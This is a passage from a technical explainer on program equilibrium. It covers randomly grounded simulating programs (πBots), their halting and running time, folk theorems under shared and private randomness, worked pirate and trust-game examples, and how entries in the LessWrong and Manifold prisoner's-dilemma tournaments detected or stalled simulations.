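The shared sequence limits how deep the tree of calls can grow, though the calls still branch. Every simulated program is on an earlier time step than the program that runs it, and a program on time step 1 simulates no others. All the branches therefore end at or before the same number in the sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs halt with probability 1 for any number of players, even if their grounding probabilities differ, as long as each is above zero.

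The tree can still be very large. In the example, player 1's program directly runs nine simulations, three in each of the three earlier rounds. Each program in round 2 also runs its own simulations of round 1, and each program in round 3 runs its own simulations of rounds 1 and 2, which brings the total to 63. With three players, the total for T earlier rounds is 4^T − 1, which is more than a million when T is 10.

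The average running time is infinite even though the programs always halt. With ε at 0.1, each extra round is 0.9 times as likely as the one before but takes about four times as much work, so the rare long games add more and more to the average, without limit. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average is infinite for any number of players if at least two programs ground with probability below 1/2.

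Almost all of this work is repetition. All simulations of the same program in the same round use the same shared numbers, so they produce the same result. A computer can store each result the first time and look it up afterwards, which is called memoization. The nested simulations must also use the stored results, since most of the repetition happens in them.

With storage, the example needs nine simulations instead of 63, and ten earlier rounds need 30 instead of more than a million. The average number of simulations for three players becomes 3(1−ε)/ε, which is 27 when ε is 0.1 and 297 when it is 0.01. The running time also depends on how long π takes to process the history. Cooper and colleagues show that if that time grows polynomially with the number of rounds, the average running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

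### Hiding private random numbers

Storing and sharing a history works only if every program computes the same one. Private random numbers would prevent this. Suppose player 2's program defects whenever its first private number is below 0.3. The programs of players 1 and 3 don't have player 2's private numbers, so each has to supply its own when it simulates player 2's program. Player 1's program might then record a defection while player 3's records cooperation, and the real player 2 might do either.

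Cooper and colleagues therefore hide any action that could depend on private numbers. If a simulated program reads its private sequence, the program that runs it receives a special symbol instead of an action. Everyone's history contains the same symbol in the same place, and the players can agree to treat it as a violation.

The rule applies to any program that reads its private numbers, whether or not they affect its action. No general procedure can determine whether the numbers affect the action, for much the same reason that none can determine whether a program halts. A program may pass its private sequence to a simulation without breaking the rule, as long as it doesn't read the numbers itself.

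Some programs need private randomness, because a player who can read the shared sequence can predict any punishment that depends on it. If the best punishment is to choose unpredictably between two actions, the punishing programs must use private random numbers, and their actions also appear as symbols. The other programs then have to recognise that they should punish the first player to break the agreement, not the players who responded.

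Filan thought this condition would be hard to agree on, since a player might reasonably think that private random numbers are theirs to use. Oesterheld accepted that the condition should depend on the game. If there are 20 things to steal and a thief chooses one at random, the others may be able to protect themselves only by treating any private randomness as suspicious. In other games, private randomness may do no harm. He also raised the case of a player choosing a password. If the player's program chooses it using shared numbers, every other program can work it out, and only the threat of punishment prevents the other players from using it.

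### Opponents written by someone else

The programs can also halt against an unfamiliar opponent. Cooper and colleagues prove this for games in which every program but one is a correlated ε-grounded πBot with a grounding probability above zero. The unfamiliar program can be anything that meets the following conditions when it runs the submitted programs against one another:

- It doesn't run itself.
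- It passes on the shared sequence with at most c numbers removed from the front, where c is fixed in advance. It may remove none.
- It starts only finitely many of these simulations directly.
- It halts if all of them halt.
- It doesn't supply specially chosen random sequences that would otherwise occur with probability 0.

The last three conditions hold with probability 1, not necessarily in every possible run.

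A plain copier that runs one of its opponents on the unchanged sequence qualifies, with c equal to 0. The πBots still shorten the sequence whenever they run, although it doesn't get one step shorter with every call, as it does between two πBots.

For larger values of c, the unfamiliar program might remove the number that would have made the others ground. The proof therefore relies on c+1 consecutive numbers that are all below every πBot's ε. Even after the unfamiliar program removes c of them, the next number is below ε, so any πBot it runs grounds immediately. Such a run of numbers eventually appears with probability 1. When ε is 0.1 and c is 2, it takes about 1,110 numbers on average, although the programs may well halt sooner.

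The guarantee covers only one unfamiliar program at a time. If two players submitted plain copiers that ran each other and passed on the sequence unchanged, neither program would halt, whatever the third player submitted.

Halting also requires less coordination than cooperation does. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of random numbers and many ways to turn them into a test for "below ε". Oesterheld called the need to agree on these a disadvantage of the new programs compared with the original ε-grounded πBot. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond exactly to players in one repeated game. If they choose different sequences, each program computes a history that the others don't share, so the result is the same as if their randomness were private.

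### The folk theorem for any number of players

When the players agree on ε and the sequence, their programs are all in the same round of the same imagined game. Two programs that start with heads and then play the opposite of each other's last move now always match, because they no longer run separate chains of different lengths.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if all but one of the programs are correlated πBots with the same ε, and the remaining program halts against them, then every player's average payoff is exactly ε times their average total in the repeated game. A player who deviates therefore has no more options than a player in the repeated game, except for reading private numbers, which the others can punish.

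A folk theorem follows. It applies to any set of average payoffs that the players can reach, including by coordinating their random choices, and that gives each player strictly more than their minimax value. For small enough ε, correlated ε-grounded πBots have a program equilibrium with exactly these payoffs. The theorem holds for any number of players, but fails in general without the shared sequence.

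The proof starts with a schedule that assigns every player an action at each time step. The schedule produces the chosen payoffs on average, and comes close to them when averaged from any later time step, so no player ever benefits from deviating. Each program follows the schedule as long as everyone else has. If a player deviates, the others hold that player to its minimax value from then on.

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, for instance, correlated πBots can sustain an unequal agreement with payoffs of 3.4 for player 1 and 1.8 for player 2, which Oesterheld's original ε-grounded πBots can't. Player 2's program always cooperates, and player 1's cooperates on roughly three of every five time steps, in a fixed pattern that player 2's program can check. If player 2's program defects, player 2 gains 1 when that round is the real game and otherwise gets 1 instead of about 1.8. With ε at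 0.01, the expected gain is 0.01 and the expected loss is about 0.79.

Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, this one leaves out payoffs equal to a player's minimax value. A πBot that grounds can't punish anyone, so the agreement must give each player more than their minimax value. However, this theorem also covers outcomes that the players can reach only by randomising together.

Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems, which game theorists often regard as good news. The theorems allow cooperation, but they also allow outcomes where a player gets barely more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. Having so many equilibria also makes it harder for players to settle on the same one. He thought a shared random sequence might help a little, because players can use it to mix two agreements and reach any compromise between them.

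### Devices that stop the simulations from outside

Cooper and colleagues' programs have to coordinate their own stopping. Two other proposals give this job to a device outside the programs.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, developed their programs for players who have private information. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm its military strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country would like to reveal this information only to a player whose program will keep to an agreement. Each program therefore outputs whom to inform and how to act, and it simulates the other programs to check both outputs.

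The device reads the list of unfinished calls and draws one random number for each level of simulation. Every program on the same level receives the same number, so they all ground together. Each program also receives the number for the next level. It does not receive its own depth, because it could exploit that just as it could exploit a known budget.

Grounding is harder in this setting because a program may not know the agreed action until the others reveal their information. Before acting, it runs shortened versions of the others' programs, which stop as soon as they try to call another program. The proof that every program halts therefore requires two low numbers in a row. With ε at 0.1, two in a row take about 110 levels to appear on average, compared with 10 for a single low number.

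DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a slightly weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a player might gain a small amount by deviating. This gain is at most the highest payoff in the game multiplied by (1−ε)^(−2) − 1, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01. It is possible because the programs sometimes cooperate without checking whether the others will. In rare cases, the shortened calls also cause the programs to punish others that would have cooperated. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs choose only between the agreed action and a punishment, whereas a correlated πBot can follow any computable strategy for the repeated game.

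In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let the device run all the simulations. Before the players act, the device tries to simulate the whole game, including its own use by the simulated players. Each attempt fails with a small probability, such as 1%. When one fails, the innermost players act first. The players one level up see those actions and then act, and so on up to the real game.

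The device runs each level once and shows the result to everyone, so the calls form a chain however many players there are. Three earlier rounds with three players take nine simulated actions, the same number as for a correlated πBot that stores its results. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as, very roughly, a version of this device that the players run themselves.

The simulations must be nested, because if the device showed the players one ordinary simulation of a prisoner's dilemma, they would know that they were in the real game and would defect. Kovarik and colleagues show that with nested simulations, a player has a 1% chance of being in the real game whether they have seen five earlier rounds or fifty. They prove that the game is equivalent to a repeated one and that the same folk theorem holds for any number of players.

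The possible agreements include unfair ones. For example, one player could insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of earlier rounds is divisible by ten. With the usual payoffs and a small failure probability, that player would earn about 3.1 and the other about 2.7. Kovarik and colleagues still expect the device to help in practice, because using it is voluntary and players would do so only if they expected to gain. This protects players from doing worse than they would without the device, but the benefits can still be split unevenly.

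The players must also trust whoever runs the device. In Kovarik and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each gives her a program that turns a list of earlier donations into a new one. Cecile runs the nested simulations and pays only the final amounts. The programs receive only the list, so they can't detect which run is real. If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing copy of the banks' systems for every simulation.

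## What is lost when each program has only private randomness

A shared random sequence lets any number of programs stop together and play out the same imagined game. If each program instead receives only a private sequence, it can still synchronize its own simulations. Cooper and colleagues call the program for this case the uncorrelated ε-grounded πBot. It works like the correlated version, except that it finds its time step from its private sequence and passes shortened copies of that sequence to the programs it simulates. The results on halting and running time still hold. The special symbol that hid private choices is unnecessary because the simulating program supplies every number itself.

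Simulations reveal less when each program has only private randomness. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program using player 1's random numbers, while the real program uses player 2's. The simulation samples what player 2's program might do, with the right probabilities, but gives no information about what it will do this time. Filan thought private randomness might be the more realistic assumption.

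Each program also simulates its own version of the game. Oesterheld called the exchanges inside such simulations "complete fiction" and gave Filan the example of two players who want to deter a third, Alice. In the first player's simulations, Alice defects and the other two punish her together. In the second player's simulations, everyone cooperates. In the real game, the first player therefore punishes Alice alone, which happened in neither set of simulations.

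Filan suspected that a program might also mistake a punisher for the player who first broke the agreement. Oesterheld thought it wouldn't, because the first player's program uses the same random numbers throughout when it simulates the second's. Its history therefore includes the defection by Alice that the second program is punishing. The histories still differ from program to program, though each is consistent with itself.

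### Three pirates and a lawyer

Cooper and colleagues show what this can cost with a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with more than a fair share, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split. The payoffs are as follows:

- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does.
- Otherwise, if anyone defects, the defectors get 14 each and the others get nothing. If all three defect, only pirates 1 and 2 get 14.
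- If nobody defects and at most one pirate hires a lawyer, everyone gets 10, except that a pirate with a lawyer gets 9.

A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 instead of 10. The others can hold the defector to 9 by hiring lawyers, but only if both do it. They can also defect, which leaves a cooperator with nothing but doesn't hurt pirate 1 or pirate 2 if that pirate is defecting too.

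With a shared sequence, the pirates can sustain full cooperation. Each program cooperates until any pirate does something else, and then hires a lawyer. The programs record the same history, so the other two pirates always punish a defector together. If the round in which a pirate first defects is the real game, which has probability ε, the pirate gains 4. Otherwise the real game comes later and the pirate loses 1. Defecting therefore doesn't raise the pirate's expected payoff if ε is at most 1/5.

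Suppose the programs have only private sequences, and pirate 1 submits a new program. The program finds the first number below ε in its sequence, then defects if the next number is below 3/4 and cooperates otherwise.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and pirate 2's private sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.58. Pirate 2's program simulates three earlier rounds by removing up to three numbers from the front. The 0.04 and the 0.58 stay in the sequence every time, so the simulated pirate 1 reads 0.58 and defects in all three rounds. If the fifth number were 0.91 instead, the simulated pirate 1 would cooperate in all three.

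Pirate 1's program defects either in every round that pirate 2's program simulates or in none of them, so simulating more rounds gives pirate 2 no better chance of catching the deviation. A program that made a fresh choice in each round would be easier to catch, because it would almost certainly defect at least once in a hundred rounds. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect the deviation in at most 3/4 of games. Their sequences are independent of each other and of pirate 1's, so neither detection depends on the other or on whether pirate 1 really defects.

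Suppose the others detect the deviation as often as they can, 3/4 of the time. If they punish it by hiring lawyers, there are two cases:

- Both hire a lawyer with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9.
- Otherwise, with probability 7/16, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating. Pirate 1 defects 3/4 of the time, so the average is 13.

Pirate 1's overall average is 9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10.75.

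If the others punish by defecting, the cases depend on what pirate 1 does:

- Pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4 and gets 14, whatever the others do.
- Pirate 1 cooperates with probability 1/4 and gets 10 if neither of the others punishes, which has probability 1/16. Otherwise pirate 1 gets nothing.

This average is 14 × 3/4 + 10 × 1/4 × 1/16 = 10 21/32, or about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues check that the punishers can't do better by mixing the two responses. Pirate 1 would earn only 10 by cooperating, so three uncorrelated πBots that always cooperate are not an equilibrium.

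The table gives pirate 1's average payoff at different probabilities, again supposing that the others detect the deviation as often as possible. It shows why pirate 1 chooses something like 3/4.

| Probability that pirate 1 defects | Others hire lawyers | Others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 0.9 | 9.87 | 12.61 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

When pirate 1 rarely defects, the two punishers rarely hire lawyers in the same game, but defecting is an effective punishment because pirate 1 is usually cooperating. When pirate 1 defects most of the time, both punishers usually hire lawyers in the same game, and defecting is nearly useless. Between about 0.69 and 0.88, neither punishment is enough.

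The same weakness affects uncorrelated πBots in every game. A player can deviate with any probability q and tie the deviation to a number that all simulations in a tree share. Each of the other programs then detects the deviation with probability at most q, and any two both detect it with probability at most q².

Cooper and colleagues turn this into a test for any agreement. Uncorrelated πBots can sustain the agreement only if no player gains from such a deviation when the others respond as harshly as they like with probability q. If every such deviation lowers the player's payoff by at least some fixed multiple of q, πBots with a small enough ε can sustain the agreement. The test leaves only borderline cases undecided.

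### When punishers don't need to act together

Hiring lawyers fails because it works only when two punishers do it in the same game. Such coincidences don't matter in games where each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, because average payoffs then depend only on how often each player takes each action.

Private sequences don't change those frequencies. A πBot's output depends only on the sequence it receives, so its output probabilities are the same whether or not the other programs receive that sequence too. Average payoffs are therefore exactly ε times the totals in the repeated game, as they are with shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem for additive games with any number of players. Uncorrelated πBots can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, if every player gets strictly more than their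 minimax value.

One example is the three-player game in which player 1 must punish whichever of the others defected first. Suppose player 2 defects with probability q, which gains 5q on average. Players 1 and 3 each detect this with probability at least q(1−ε), and each one's punishment costs player 2 an amount of 3. The average change in player 2's payoff is therefore at most

5q − 6q(1−ε),

which is negative when ε is below 1/6. The limit was the same with a shared sequence. Players 1 and 3 now often punish in different games, but two separate losses of 3 cost player 2 as much on average as a single loss of 6.

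The prisoner's dilemma is also additive, so two players with private random sequences can still sustain the lopsided agreement in which one earns 3.4 and the other 1.8.

### Checking a random choice against a schedule

Private randomness is sometimes enough even when payoffs aren't additive. In the earlier trust game, player 2 keeps either $4 or $2 of the $6 that results if player 1 sends the $3 instead of keeping it. Oesterheld's original πBots couldn't sustain an agreement in which player 1 always sends the money and player 2 varies the split, but uncorrelated πBots can, by using a fixed schedule:

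- Player 2's program keeps $2 on odd time steps and $4 on even ones.
- Player 1's program keeps the $3 if the latest round it recorded was odd and player 2 took $4 in it. Otherwise it sends the money.

Step 1 is the most likely, so player 2 is on an odd step slightly more than half the time. With ε = 0.01, player 1 earns about $3.005 on average by sending the money, slightly more than the $3 from keeping it. Player 2 earns about $2.995 on average. If player 2 switched to a program that always takes $4, player 1's program would keep the money in almost half of the games, and player 2 would earn only about $2.01 on average.

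Private sequences even help here. If player 1's program could tell that the real player 2 was on an even step, it would do better to keep the money. But its own time step is unrelated to player 2's, so it can only go by the average over player 2's steps, which favours sending.

### Sampling the other player twice

In a harsher version of the trust game, player 2 either keeps all $6 or returns $4. The players want player 1 to send the money and player 2 to return $4, so that player 1 earns $4 and player 2 earns $2.

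Uncorrelated πBots can't sustain this. Suppose player 2's program keeps everything with probability q, and player 1's detects this with probability q and keeps the $3 in response. Player 2 earns on average

(1−q)(2+4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

Player 2 earns the most when q is 1/4, getting $2.25 instead of $2. For small q, player 2 gains about 4q from the greedy choices and loses about 2q when player 1 withholds the money.

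Cooper and colleagues solve the problem with two different programs. Player 2 submits one that always returns $4 and simulates nobody. Player 1's program splits its private sequence in two, for example into the numbers in odd and even positions, and runs player 2's program once on each half. It sends the money only if both runs return $4.

A greedy player 2 now has to pass two independent tests, so its average payoff is (1−q)²(2+4q), which never exceeds 2 and is about 1.69 when q is 1/4. Player 2 can't gain by changing programs. Player 1 can't either, because keeping the money would earn only $3, so the two programs form an equilibrium.

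The two runs halt because player 2's program doesn't simulate any other program. If both programs simulated each other using independent random sequences, the calls would branch without a common stopping point. Oesterheld told Filan that when only one player needs to simulate, that player's program could take 10,000 samples.

Player 1's program also commits player 1 to a severe response. If player 2 were greedy only 10% of the time, sending the money would still earn player 1 $3.60 on average, but the program keeps the $3 after a single greedy result. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without this commitment. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 or walk out. If she lends, the robot either cooperates, which earns each of them $20,000, or steals the loan. For a small fee, Alice can learn exactly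 how often the robot cooperates, but not what it will do this time. She then makes whichever choice is better for her.

Alice will lend to any robot that cooperates more than five times in six, so Bob has no reason to offer one that cooperates much more often. But at that rate her expected profit is close to zero and doesn't cover the simulation fee, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. Simulation helps if Alice can also lend on safer but less profitable terms. Bob must then make the robot cooperate about 88% of the time to keep her from choosing those terms, and both players profit if the fee is low.

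### What every simulationist program can miss

A program can defeat a deviation that depends on one number by taking more samples, so a cleverer program might still let the pirates cooperate. To rule this out, Cooper and colleagues need a precise definition of a simulationist program, which uses its opponents' code only by running it. Such a program may choose any random sequence for these runs, and it may run itself. But whenever it runs a submitted program, the opponents in that run must be other submitted programs or simulationist programs.

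Without this last condition, a program could learn about its opponent's text indirectly. Suppose the opponent is an ε-grounded FairBot, and the program runs it against a third program that cooperates only with texts that begin with a space. The FairBot simulates the third program and usually copies its action, so the FairBot's action reveals whether its own text begins with a space.

Cooper and colleagues also exclude programs that would run forever if another player deviated. The submitted programs must still halt if one player switches to a different program that halts wherever the original did. All ε-grounded πBots meet this condition.

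Their negative result then relies on a deviation that no amount of sampling can expose:

1. A simulationist program's time step is one plus the length of the longest chain of nested simulations it starts. This depends on its random sequence.
2. A player replaces their program with one that first runs the original and measures its time step. If the step is below some number t, the new program outputs what the original did. From step t upwards, it deviates.
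3. Any other program on step t or lower simulates only programs on steps below t. There the new program acts exactly like the original, so the other program gets the same results as before and acts as it would have done.
4. Only a program on step t+1 or higher can detect the deviation.

This is a milder form of defecting on a full budget of gas, because the other players may detect the deviation, but only if they draw a higher time step.

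The theorem compares the programs to players in a simpler game, where each player independently draws a time step, learns exactly how the others would behave on every earlier step, and then acts. If a set of simulationist programs is an equilibrium, the simpler game must have strategies that earn the same payoffs. Under those strategies, no player can gain by switching to a fixed alternative on all steps from any t onwards. Because these players learn exact probabilities instead of samples, programs cannot sustain payoffs for which no such strategies exist, however many samples they take.

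### Why no simulationist programs let all three pirates cooperate

Suppose the pirates submit simulationist programs that always cooperate with one another. Let t be the highest step that pirate 1 reaches or passes with probability at least 3/4. Such a step exists because every program is on at least step 1 and the probability of reaching a given step falls towards zero as the steps get higher.

Now suppose pirate 1 defects on step t and above, which happens with probability p ≥ 3/4. Even if the other pirates always defected in response, pirate 1 would average at least 14 × 3/4 = 10.5. The others must therefore use lawyers.

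Assume, to make the punishment as strong as possible, that pirate 3 always hires one. Pirate 2 can respond only on step t+1 or higher, which has some probability d. When pirate 2 does hire a lawyer, pirate 1 loses 1. When pirate 2 doesn't, pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting. The average change in pirate 1's payoff is

4p(1−d) − d.

This is positive unless d is at least 4p/(4p+1), which is at least 3/4 because p is at least 3/4. Pirate 2 must therefore reach step t+1 with probability at least 3/4.

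But then pirate 2 can defect on step t+1 and above. Defecting in response doesn't stop pirate 2 either, since the first two defectors always get 14. By the same calculation, pirate 1 must reach step t+2 with probability at least 3/4. That contradicts the choice of t as the highest step for which this is true.

Pirates 1 and 2 could deter each other only if each were likely to simulate more deeply than the other at every depth, which is impossible for programs that halt. Simulation is therefore weaker than text comparison when randomness is private. Three copies of Tennenholtz's exact-copy program can secure 10 gold pieces each without random numbers, because each would detect a changed text with certainty. Pirates who only simulate still lose at most one gold piece each, because if all three always hire lawyers, each gets 9 and nobody gains by doing anything else.

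### Which equilibria remain unknown

This negative result, Theorem 8 in Cooper and colleagues' paper, can rule out agreements, but it doesn't guarantee that programs exist for the ones it leaves open. It also allows each player's time steps to follow any distribution, which some agreements require. In one of their examples, a government chooses between democracy and dictatorship while 99 citizens choose whether to pay taxes. The players want a democracy in which everyone pays.

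A citizen who evades taxes gains 1 under democracy. If the government responds by becoming a dictatorship, a citizen who is evading loses 10, but one who is paying taxes loses only 0.1. A citizen who evades only very rarely will usually be paying when the government responds, so to deter rare evasion, the government must be much more likely than any citizen to reach the highest steps. But a government that seizes power gains 1 unless all 99 citizens evade taxes together, in which case it loses 100. For the citizens to all detect a frequent seizure at once, they must usually be on a later step than the government.

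Geometric distributions can't meet both requirements, because if the government is more likely than a citizen to reach high steps, it is also more likely to reach low ones. Cooper and colleagues find other distributions that meet both. The government is on step 1 with probability 4/5, and each citizen is on step 2 with probability 99/100. In the remaining cases both can reach very high steps, and the government is about 20 times as likely as a citizen to do so. Nobody has shown that actual programs can sustain the agreement.

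The two-player case is also open. The pirates' contradiction requires two punishers at once. For two players, Cooper and colleagues prove that a large class of efficient agreements passes the test if both players get strictly more than their minimax values. In this class, any other pair of strategies makes at least one player worse off, and adding up the effects of each player changing strategy alone also leaves at least one player worse off. Cooper and colleagues don't know whether simulationist programs can always secure these agreements.

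They sketch a program that might come closer. It draws its time step from any chosen distribution and takes several independent samples of every program on the early steps, but only one on each later step. It also checks whether each simulated action was the correct response to what that program had itself simulated, so that it doesn't punish a program for carrying out a punishment. They conjecture which equilibria this program can secure but don't prove the conjecture.

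In February 2026, Oesterheld told Filan that there was still no full characterisation for simulationist programs with private randomness. More recent work has gone in other directions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) avoids simulation because programs that naively simulate each other can run forever, and instead studies deterministic programs that search for proofs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes randomly grounded simulation as the robust way to reach program equilibrium, but replaces the programs with plain-language strategies that a language model interprets.

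## Opponents that waste time or detect simulation

The theorems about ε-grounded programs rely on two assumptions that can fail on real computers. The first is that a player looking for a better reply can choose only programs that halt. The second is that a simulated program receives exactly the same input as a real one.

Duclaux and colleagues build the halting assumption into their definitions. Players may submit only programs from a fixed, finite set in which every program halts against every other and against a copy of itself. This rules out a plain copier, which halts against every depth-limited copier F_k but not against another plain copier.

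Excluding programs that never halt leaves out opponents that can hurt the other player without gaining anything themselves. Under Fortnow's rules, a player who submits a program that loops forever earns nothing. An ε-grounded FairBot facing this program halts only when it grounds. With ε at 0.01, FairBot earns 3 in one game out of a hundred and nothing in the others, an average of 0.03. Against DefectBot, it would average 0.99.

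Time limits cause a different problem, because they let a program block simulation by running slowly. Without a limit, a deterministic program that halts in the real game also halts when another program simulates it on the same input. With a limit of ten seconds, a program can take nine and still finish, but an opponent that simulates it twice needs eighteen and runs out of time. The slow program doesn't have to detect the simulation, since it does the same thing every time.

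### Clues that a run is a simulation

A simulated program can often detect that it is running inside another program. One way is to test how much room is left on the call stack, the computer's record of unfinished calls, which has a maximum size. Before LessWrong's 2013 tournament, someone pointed out that a program can call functions inside one another until the computer reports an error. The error comes sooner in a simulation because the simulating program already occupies part of the stack, which is almost empty at the start of the real game. A program can test for missing memory in the same way, by requesting more until none is left. It can also check the clock. If two seconds of the game passed before it started, it must be running inside another program.

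A simulator can hide these traces by running its opponent in a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer, with a fresh stack and its own clock. A participant in the 2013 discussion suggested making that clock run fast. If it ran 100 times too fast, an opponent designed to stop within ten seconds would stop after a tenth of a second, which leaves time for 100 runs. But if the opponent's author knows how fast the real computer is, the opponent can detect the simulation by counting how many additions it completes per second of clock time, because it would complete only a hundredth of the usual number.

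Altering an opponent's random numbers is risky too. Suppose a programmer tries to shorten chains of simulations by giving the simulated opponent only random numbers below 0.01, so that ε-grounded programs ground immediately. Another player can submit a program that cooperates if its first random number is below 0.01 and defects otherwise. This program always cooperates in the simulation, but in the real game it defects 99% of the time and earns 3.99 on average.

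Clues don't need to be perfect to be useful. Let q be the probability that an opponent defects in the real game and s the probability that it defects when the ε-grounded FairBot simulates it. Its average payoff is

3 + q − 3(1−ε)s.

Defecting in response to a clue therefore raises an opponent's payoff only if the clue is more than 3(1−ε) times as likely in the real game as in a simulation, or about three times when ε is 0.01. For example, an opponent that defects whenever it finds a clue present in 90% of real games earns 3.31 if the clue also appears in 20% of simulations, but 2.71 if it appears in 40%. A noisy clock may therefore be harmless, but an opponent can earn 4 if the call stack always reveals the simulation.

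Small differences between simulations and the real game affected how some entries fared in a tournament on Manifold, a website where people bet on the answers to questions. Contestants in *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* wrote JavaScript programs. The organiser supplied a function for simulating other programs, but in its simulations one function had a different name than in the real games, and one variable was missing. One entry used such differences to detect simulations and then shut down the tournament, which disqualified whichever program had started the simulation. The winner, a user called Multicore, didn't use the supplied function and instead fit a copy of the code that ran the real games within the character limit.

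### Who pays for a timeout

Alex Mennen, who ran the 2013 tournament, tried to write rules that gave nobody a reason to cause timeouts. Each program had ten seconds. If it didn't answer in time, its player received the payoff for cooperating, and the other player received the payoff for facing a defector. With the payoffs used here, the rules look like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other times out |
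|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Time out | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always earns 1 more than timing out, so nobody gains by letting their own program run too long. Causing the other program to time out is no better than causing it to defect.

However, a contestant noticed before the deadline that if an opponent is going to defect anyway, a program can make it time out without losing points, lowering the opponent's score from 1 to 0. This doesn't matter to players who care only about their own points, but it helps in a tournament that rewards the highest score. Mennen expected the effect to be small with many entries. The contestant replied that it could add up if every skilled player did the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward contestants without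 encouraging such spite.

Other rules directly reward a program when its opponent times out. In a sequel to its first tournament, Manifold gave 0 to a program that didn't answer within a second and the highest payoff to its opponent, whatever the opponent played. Suppose a program takes almost all its allotted time and then defects. An ε-grounded FairBot that simulates it can't finish in time. With ε at 0.01, the slow program earns 1.03 under Mennen's rules, the same as DefectBot, but 4 under the sequel's. The ε-grounded FairBot earns 0 in both cases.

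The first Manifold tournament disqualified any program that took more than a second, even once. This gave contestants a reason to stall or crash rivals that simulated them. The organiser listed one program as disqualified for "daring to simulate" another.

### Random players and a nine-second wait

Each of the 21 entries in Mennen's tournament played every other entry once. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time, and the other two about half the time. Glass attributes this result to the fragility of program analysis.

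Luck is a better explanation, because the three entries that always cooperated should have scored about the same but got 24, 26 and 28 points. Over the 100 reruns of the tournament, their averages were within 0.06 points of one another. The three random players fell to third, sixth and seventh, behind two entries that examined their opponents.

A contestant called Quinn placed first in the reruns with a program that cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected. Quinn assumed that any opponent that ran the program more than once would see it defect and defect in return. Such an opponent would score 1 if it finished and 0 if it ran out of time, so Quinn added the wait to make it run out of time.

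One entry that timed out began by running its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot. Running Quinn's program twice would have taken 18 seconds. But Quinn may have misjudged this entry, because in the original tournament it cooperated with a program that defected against everyone. If it would also have cooperated with Quinn's program, the wait lost Quinn points.

Quinn's program also included a timing check meant to catch rivals who deleted its waiting instructions before simulating it, but no rival had tried this.

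The wait can't have raised Quinn's score through timeouts, because an opponent's timeout gave Quinn no more points than a defection. It could only lower other contestants' scores, by at most one point each when they would otherwise have defected. But first and second place were 0.93 points apart, so one lost point could have changed their order.

The contestant selbram's entry, which came second in the reruns, was a copier that also tested whether its opponent could correctly reproduce the opponent's own source code. A program that simulates others must be able to do this to show them its code, while CooperateBot and random players don't need to. selbram wanted to defect against programs that didn't meaningfully simulate their opponents, and expected many copiers to pass the test. In the original tournament, the program didn't cooperate with any opponent.

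Several other entries ran a timer alongside each simulation. If the simulation took too long, they stopped it and defected before their own ten seconds were up.

The results reflect the mix of entrants more than they show which programs support stable cooperation. A copier that in practice always defected came second because many opponents played at random, always cooperated or failed to punish it. It would have done badly in a field of working copiers. Some programs also didn't do what their authors intended. The entry that timed out against Quinn was missing most of its features, which its author had removed shortly before the deadline because of bugs.

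### Simulation in repeated matches

In 2014 LessWrong held another tournament, in which eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds. According to Glass, the organisers supplied simulation as a built-in function, isolated from the rest of the system, because analysing code had proved fragile.

If a match has a known number of rounds and a program simulates only later rounds, the simulations eventually stop because each nested one is closer to round 100, the last round. One contestant described how a program can also simulate later rounds to prevent defections at the end. It cooperates until round 98 as long as its opponent does, then simulates the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100. If the opponent would defect in either, or if the simulation times out, the program defects from round 98 onwards. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that had planned to cooperate until round 99 then earns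 2 in the last three rounds instead of 9. In the tournament, though, defections in the last two rounds were common.

DavidMonRoBot, which tied for first place, checked whether its opponent simulated other programs by running it, with a time limit, against a program built to time out. An opponent that tried to simulate that program got stuck, while one that didn't simulate it answered quickly. DavidMonRoBot then looked for ways to exploit opponents that answered quickly and played tit for tat against the rest. It limited its own simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that programs simulating it would be less likely to time out.

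Another entry, SimHatingTitForTat, was meant to punish programs that used simulation to exploit it. It had no direct way to detect this, so it defected against any opponent that had ever departed from tit for tat. It regularly survived the first elimination round but never reached the last.

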